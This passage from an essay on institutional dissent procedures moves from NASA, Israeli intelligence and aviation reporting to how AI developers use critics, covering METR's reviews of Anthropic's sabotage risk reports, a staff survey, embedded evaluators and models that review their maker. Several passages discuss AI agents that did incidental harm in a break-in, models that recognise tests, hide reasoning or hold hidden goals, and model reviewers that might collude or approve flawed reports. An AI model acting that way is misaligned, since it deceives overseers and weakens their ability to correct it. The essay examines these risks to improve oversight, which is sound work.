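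The new system had a public test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that foam damage would mainly endanger the shuttle, since the crew could shelter in the space station. The two men recorded their objections but did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely. That does not prove Griffin was right, but he had heard the objections directly from them and answered them.

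The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft was a harder test of formal dissent procedures. In June 2024, five thrusters failed as the spacecraft approached the space station with two astronauts aboard. The crew recovered four and docked. Engineers and managers from NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether Starliner could safely bring the astronauts home. NASA brought it back empty in September, and the astronauts returned in another spacecraft the following March.

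An independent team interviewed 66 people about the mission, and NASA released the team's report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes findings that resemble those on Columbia. Some staff felt they had to prove the spacecraft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Strong personalities in NASA's programme and at Boeing presented the data so optimistically that they discouraged dissent, and one interviewee compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case it settled how the crew would return.

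Roulette quotes another interviewee in a news report as saying there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". NASA had had a written procedure for about twenty years. Staff may not have known about it, or may not have thought it suited a dispute between NASA and a contractor during a flight. Neither The Space Review nor NASA's announcement mentions anyone using it. A member of NASA's outside safety panel thought declaring the thruster failure a mishap right after docking would have made it much clearer who was to decide.

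The doubters eventually got their way, and the decision may have saved lives. On the empty return flight, a thruster in the crew capsule failed, leaving only one that could do the same job. According to the report, losing that one too would have killed a crew. But the astronauts were safe on the station during the argument, so caution meant waiting, whereas before the flight it would have meant postponing a launch. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and NASA had accepted the risk without determining whether they could withstand the heat.

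NASA concluded that its wish for two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. The schedule probably made this worse, because the official launch date was less than six months away for 41 of the 60 months before the flight. An engineer who wanted a long investigation of the thrusters would usually have seemed to be asking for it at the last minute.

### Israel's devil's advocates

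Israeli military intelligence has a permanent unit whose staff argue against the service's assessments. The unit dates from reforms made after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. Intelligence chiefs had assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had the weapons to counter Israel's air force, and they took the troops massing at the Suez Canal to be on an exercise. In the week before the war, a junior officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise was cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on.

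Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in military intelligence, described the unit in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Experienced officers write papers against the prevailing view, including on dangers that nobody expects, and send them directly to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers. Any analyst can also write a memo disagreeing with their own department. The memos address the failure in Siman-Tov's case. The unit is meant to challenge assumptions that no analyst has thought to question, so it is also a remedy for shared blind spots.

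The Israeli military's devil's advocate unit did not prevent Israel from being surprised on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The military's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had long believed Hamas was deterred and incapable of a large invasion. Israeli media have reported that the head of the unit questioned this belief in papers sent to senior officers in the weeks before the attack. It is hard to tell from these reports how specific the papers were.

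If the reports are right, the warning reached people with authority but did not persuade them. One possible reason is that officers expect a devil's advocate to disagree. If the unit opposes the prevailing view on ten subjects and that view is wrong on one, officers can learn which one only by reading the unit's arguments with an open mind. Experiments have also found appointed critics less effective than people who sincerely disagree.

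Sincere disagreement also failed. The New York Times reported that Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas attack plan more than a year before the October 2023 attack, and that in July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched it. A colonel praised her analysis but called the scenario imaginary. The channel worked in the sense that he answered her, but he judged the evidence by the assumption it should have led him to doubt.

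### Aviation's small reports

US aviation has a reporting system that people can use even if they have no objection to make. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its pilots misunderstood how low they could safely fly, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the rest of the industry.

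The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in short reports of hazards and mistakes, including their own. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, look for patterns and send alerts to whoever can fix the problem.

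People who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported the event within ten days, provided that the violation was not deliberate and did not involve a crime or an accident, and that the pilot has a clean record over the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. This immunity gives people a selfish reason to report, which the other procedures lack, and the system now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

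Pilots' reports are too selective to show how common a mistake is, since pilots who fear a penalty are more likely to file them. But a reporter does not need to understand the problem, prove anything or accuse anyone. An analyst who reads five accounts of confusion at one airport may realize that the approach is badly designed, even if each pilot noticed only their own mistake.

OpenAI could have used something similar before the Hugging Face break-in, when two groups of its staff had separately noticed the agents' message board. Neither group would have needed to be alarmed to send in a report. If each had written two sentences about what it saw, one person reading both reports could have connected them.

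NASA set up an anonymous safety reporting system for its own staff in 1987, after the Challenger disaster. Staff mail a report to a contractor, who removes anything that identifies the sender before passing the report on. An investigator who accidentally learns who sent it has to leave the case. The system had received at least 808 reports by 2020, about 25 a year.

### What each feature seems to achieve

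| | State Department | NRC, Differing Professional Opinion | NASA, dissenting opinion | Aviation reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Policy planning staff | Senior manager, after a panel's report | Responsible manager | Analysts, who send alerts |
| Time limit | 30–60 working days | 11–21 working days (2026 target) | None | None |
| Appeal | None | Executive director | Up to the head of NASA | None |
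| Anonymity | Confidential | Through a surrogate | No | Names removed |
| Use per year | About 9 | About 3 | No central record | About 100,000 |

Requiring an institution to answer objections gets them past managers who might have stopped them, but it does not ensure good answers. Several former diplomats told POGO that replies may only restate the policy. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged US strategy in Iraq through the Dissent Channel, did not recall receiving a formal reply. Empty answers are harder to give at the NRC, where all sides must first agree on what the issues are, and at NASA, where each side must set out its reasons in the same document. An AI developer could adopt either requirement with little effort.

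In technical disputes, a competent panel seems to do the most to improve the answer. Three engineers can work out whether a plant would survive an earthquake, but no panel could have settled whether Nixon should value China more than lives in East Pakistan. A panel is well suited to judging the engineer's complaint about a single-attempt test. If the complaint is that the company accepts too much risk, a panel could establish how large the risk is, but not whether the company should accept it. NRC managers may reject their panel's advice. The US Energy Department modelled its procedure partly on the NRC's, but it requires managers who depart from the panel's recommendations to get a senior official's approval.

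An appeal matters when the first decision-maker has a stake in the outcome. The fuel case shows that an appeal can succeed, but not how often appeals do. All the appeals in the table end inside the organisation, so they are of little use to someone who objects to its leadership.

Anonymity works best when reports are short and numerous and nobody needs to debate them with the sender. In a technical dispute, a surrogate can relay questions and answers but cannot disguise an argument that colleagues would recognise. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers surrogates, yet its staff still report fear and harm. It is unclear how many of those staff used a surrogate.

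Timing may matter as much as any of these. Between 2010 and 2018, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission filed about five times as many non-concurrences, which object to a draft, as Differing Professional Opinions, which challenge an established position. One reason may be that people find it easier to object before their managers have committed themselves in public. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an objection filed before the safety committee meets, with the release on hold until someone answers it.

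None of these procedures has reliably protected its users from retaliation. All the US agencies forbid it in some form, but in the few confirmed cases at the State Department, those responsible faced little punishment, which may weaken the rules as a deterrent.

### A dissent process for a government AI project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how formal dissent procedures could work if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence and ran it as a single project. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. She proposes a dissent channel for technical staff, including contractors, and argues that it should resolve disputes as well as report them.

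Her main model is the NRC. A panel, perhaps drawn from the project's internal auditors, who would not answer to the managers being challenged, would review each objection. The person objecting could use a surrogate and appeal. She also suggests extending whistleblower law to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The engineer could meet that standard more easily than the one in California's SB 53.

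If the auditors did not know enough about testing methods to judge the engineer's argument, the NRC's rule that one panel member is chosen from the objector's list would help.

Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks a panel would be too slow for some dangers. She would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once through a designated contact, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop it by pulling a cord. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and the project's board of technical experts would make the final decision. She acknowledges that someone could use this power for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

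False alarms need not take up much training time. If a project has 500 technical staff and each mistakenly halts the main training run once every two years, there will be 250 false alarms a year, or about five a week. If each halt lasts an hour, the project loses about 3% of its training time. It would lose far more if managers took a day to review each halt, and staff would probably stop halting runs if their colleagues blamed them for the delays.

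A single national project would also make retaliation more damaging. If OpenAI dismisses a researcher, they can look for work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and another developer may notice a flaw that OpenAI has missed. If the government ran the only project, a dismissed researcher would have no comparable employer, and no rival laboratory would be testing similar models with different methods.

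## Can a developer appoint its own critics?

A dissent procedure does nothing until somebody uses it. An engineer has to notice a flaw in, say, a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, decide that it matters and accept the risk of raising it. Her company could also pay someone to look for flaws in the test. Asking how many attempts the model had would be part of that person's job, so it would take no courage.

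A critic from outside the team may also spot what the team cannot. In the earlier calculation, an invented company whose staff mostly kept quiet left 64% of serious flaws unreported, including the 10% that none of them could see. If the company adds one critic who notices half of the flaws that staff can see and always reports them, the figure falls to 37%. If the critic also notices and reports half of the flaws that staff cannot see, it falls to 32%.

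In experiments, people appointed to disagree helped less than sincere dissenters, and Israeli officers may have learned to discount the objections of a unit whose task was to disagree. But a developer can ask its critics to check a claim and leave them free to agree with it. Their objections are then sincere, and their agreement is also some evidence for the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on who pays the critics, who they answer to, what they can see and whether they think like the people they are checking.

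### The pilot report of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic had two groups criticise drafts of a report on its model Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the model would act on its own in ways that helped to bring about a catastrophe, and concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report, so the company treated it as practice. One group was METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The other was Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways the company's safety methods could fail. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the team's review.

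Both groups, and Anthropic's technical staff more broadly, could read the passages that the company removed from the public version (Anthropic, 2025). According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account from the authors' side, the internal team checked the authors' facts and analysed many of the results itself. The team disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

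METR accepted the conclusion too, but had more to say about the reasoning. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR fully agreed with one of the three main claims, that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks. It "mostly" agreed with the other two, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks and that it probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR thought the model might recognise a test without writing anything to show it, in which case good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic believed.

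One of METR's smaller points was close to the engineer's, and nobody at METR had to go over a manager's head to make it. Anthropic had not published results for Opus 4 with methods that use a great deal of computation, such as taking the most common answer from 1,000 attempts. METR thought such methods might let the model reliably complete hour-long programming tasks, though it did not think this would make the model dangerous.

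METR also exposed a mistake by asking Anthropic for more detail about its claim that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning misleading. Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and the authors revised parts of the report. Somebody at Anthropic may have known this already, but the people answering for the company did not. The company found more cases of this kind in 2026, so METR had uncovered only part of the problem.

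An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant objections. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. They said more time might have settled some disagreements, but they chose to publish without waiting for consensus. They also said the exercise had led them to revise their account of the dangers and had supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models.

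METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy concerning sabotage. That answer omits most of what an outsider would want to know, because neither a technical objection like the engineer's nor an unvoiced doubt would count as a breach.

METR wanted to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact people privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account broadly matched the company's.

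### METR's reviews in 2026

METR's next two reviews also accepted Anthropic's conclusions, but with growing doubts about the evidence. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), the reviewers agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. But they were "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. They suspected the model could often tell when it was being tested, and knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. They also thought Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what the model could do alone.

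Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments had methodological problems and that the model's scores were probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage work, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer judging the model before its release would not have had this evidence.

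METR's second review of 2026, published in May, covered the risk that AI might automate research and accelerate technical progress beyond what society could manage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, had rated this risk "very low". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

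These reviews show that METR will tell a company its evidence is inadequate, and that the company will let it say so in public. They do not show what Anthropic would do if METR called a model unsafe. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review but did not, and its confidentiality check led METR to reword one minor point in the March review. METR was free to say that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. In future reviews, METR wants companies to be able to remove only confidential details.

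### What sixteen employees thought

The May review dealt mainly with a staff survey. Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's older tests that the company couldn't use them to judge how close the model was to doing a researcher's job. So Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

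| | Unlikely (below 50%) | Likely | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct the wording. Anthropic had at least disclosed the first answers in the technical document it published with the model.

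A survey is in principle a good way to reach unspoken doubts, because nobody has to volunteer them. Anthropic weakened that advantage in this survey by sending follow-up messages only to the five people whose answers implied more risk. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers said they had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, though they had seen only summaries of the exchanges. But if five people could misread the question in one direction, some of the other eleven may have misread it in the other, and Anthropic would have found out only by asking them too.

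The answer options caused a bigger problem. The lowest was a chance below 50%, so 16 employees could all have picked it while each estimating a 40% chance, which is far from "very low". Anthropic could then have reported them as unanimous.

The survey's wording also encouraged staff to give reassuring answers. Anthropic told them that the survey was one of its main ways of ruling the capability in or out, and introduced the key question as being about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people can judge such things accurately. In its own trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. That error would lead staff to overrate a model, while the survey's wording would lead them to underrate it, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

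Sixteen is also a small sample. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for chances below 1% or a space to enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report how much access each person had to the model and for how long, and suggested tracking objective measures, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Anthropic could also follow up with a few randomly chosen people from each answer group, which would take a few more messages but remove any suspicion that it was correcting only the pessimists.

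### What Anthropic's policy now requires

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy makes internal criticism a regular step. Anthropic's specialists draft each risk report and then ask colleagues to find weaknesses in its methods and gaps in its analysis. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

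If the engineer put her objection into that feedback, the board would receive it even if the chief executive had rejected it. That would make the warning much harder to lose, but it would arrive after the decision, and the policy does not require anyone to answer her. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers create much of the same risk anyway.

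At least 200 employees must receive the final report with nothing removed, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with very little removed. A tester can therefore compare the report's account of her test with what she saw. She might notice that it gives the score but leaves out the number of attempts.

Outside review is compulsory much less often. Two conditions must both hold:

- The report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must have doubled, plausibly because of such automation.
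- The public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not properly judge the risk.

The biological weapons test could be badly wrong in one report after another without meeting the first condition. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters. The trust can request an outside review at any time, but according to thezvi, it had not requested one for that report. Thezvi thought it should at least request one for the next.

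When an outside review takes place under the policy, the terms are better than those METR worked under. Reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in the company. But reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, and they have 30 days to comment, so their findings may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic says it may later require them to finish before the board's review.

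The August report discloses, through a review by one of Anthropic's own models, that staff disputed its risk rating. The policy does not require the company to publish the staff feedback itself. If Anthropic published it with the names removed, outsiders could see what the dissenters argued and judge whether the decision addressed their arguments.

### Who the critics depend on

METR and the Stress-Testing team have nearly opposite weaknesses. The internal team had the same information as the authors, but Anthropic pays its members and decides their careers. This has not obviously made them timid, since Hubinger later warned in public that AI development was becoming too fast to keep safe. METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic, but it depends on developers to show it unpublished material. If a harsh review ended that cooperation, METR would lose access to this material and could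 not give the public another review like it.

It is harder to tell whether a critic shares the developer's assumptions. Anthropic built its sabotage reports around a list of ways a model might do lasting damage, nine in 2025 and eight in 2026. METR agreed both times that low risk from everything on the list would mean low risk overall. thezvi disagreed after reading the August report, arguing that ruling out eight listed dangers does not rule out the rest, and that much of the harm in the Hugging Face affair was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. METR had no pay or rank at stake in accepting the list. Its staff may simply think about AI risk much as Anthropic's do.

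A reviewer can also miss what lies outside its brief. METR's May review covered one section of the February risk report. It left out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, where METR said it lacked the expertise to judge some questions. The missing filters fell under those sections, and The Next Web considered that gap the most serious thing in the August report.

### An auditor who answers to the board

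Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has argued since 2023 that AI developers need an internal audit function like those at banks and most large listed companies. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, usually through a committee, so the managers they check do not supervise them. Usually, the teams doing the work manage its risks, specialists advise and challenge those teams, and the auditors check both.

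Internal auditors would give OpenAI's board committee, which relies on company leaders to brief it, a second source of information. Schuett suggests that auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether auditors can recognise bad practice.

Auditors would be best at finding out whether a company does what it says. An auditor could have discovered the missing filters by typing a forbidden question into each platform and seeing whether anything blocked it. The auditor would not have to understand biology or suspect anyone to do this. If a company had 20 platforms, an auditor who tested five new ones each quarter would cover them all within a year.

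The engineer's case would be harder. An auditor could find that the engineer's manager left the objection out of his summary, but would need an expert's help to decide whether more attempts would have changed the score.

Anthropic's policy already includes something similar. The company reviews how it carries out the policy and, about once a year, hires a third party to check whether it has followed its main procedures. But this check covers only procedure, so a company could pass it with a poor test that had gone through the required approvals in order.

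### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works in the company's offices can find problems that never appeared in a report. METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic in the first half of 2026, with access to its internal systems. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a member of Anthropic's staff had started the collaboration. That report covered several developers, none of which had the right to approve it before publication. METR counted this as progress but warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

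In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By late November Anthropic's staff could tell METR anything not on a list of exceptions, while OpenAI still kept its four assessors out of its internal messaging and limited whom they could talk to.

The limit on contacts could matter more than the lack of access to messages. An evaluator who can talk to anyone might ask a junior tester what worries her about the latest results and hear about the single attempt, while one with a list of approved contacts will hear mostly from people the company trusts to speak for it. Even those people may be careful at OpenAI, since Korbak says the company faulted him for how he communicated with METR. Permission to talk may not be enough either, since an open call to Anthropic staff in 2025 led to only one interview.

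Evaluators who stay for years will also pick up the company's habits of thought and may come to like the people whose work they judge. A developer could limit this by replacing evaluators regularly, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

### Models that review their maker

Anthropic has already used one of its Claude models as a critic, to review the draft of the August 2026 risk report. A model can read far more internal messages and documents than any board member, and it doesn't risk offending a manager. thezvi notes that Claude's review raised a concern he shares, that Anthropic knows in advance what it will measure and may end up with models that do well on the measurements without being safer.

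A person would still have had to decide to publish those findings. Anthropic trained the reviewer, gave it instructions and chose what to do with its answer. Staff who know that a model reads their messages may also write down fewer doubts, and then the reviewer would find less dissent the longer the company used it.

A more basic problem arises when a model reviews a report on whether the company's models can be trusted, because a model with hidden bad goals would have a reason to approve a report that missed them. In March, METR raised a related concern about Anthropic's use of AI for another task, searching its training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power. The search had failed to run on 4% of the exercises, though staff made a basic check of those. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews and have people verify the results,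 in case one model missed something or models colluded.

Different models may be more alike than they look. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

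Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Mistakes also became more alike as models improved, so the problem may grow. Both studies relied mostly on questions with known answers. Reviewing a risk report is much more open-ended, and the overlap there could be larger or smaller.

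Suppose two models each miss 20% of the serious flaws in a report. If their misses were unrelated, only 4% of the flaws would be missed by both. If the second model misses 60% of the flaws that the first one missed, 12% are missed by both. The second model is still worth having, but together the two miss three times as many flaws as the company might expect.

A developer could check whether its critics share blind spots by planting mistakes in draft reports, such as a test result that omits the number of attempts. It could then compare which mistakes its own model, a rival's model, the Stress-Testing team and an outside evaluator catch. If they all catch and miss the same ones, hiring another critic of the same kind will add little.
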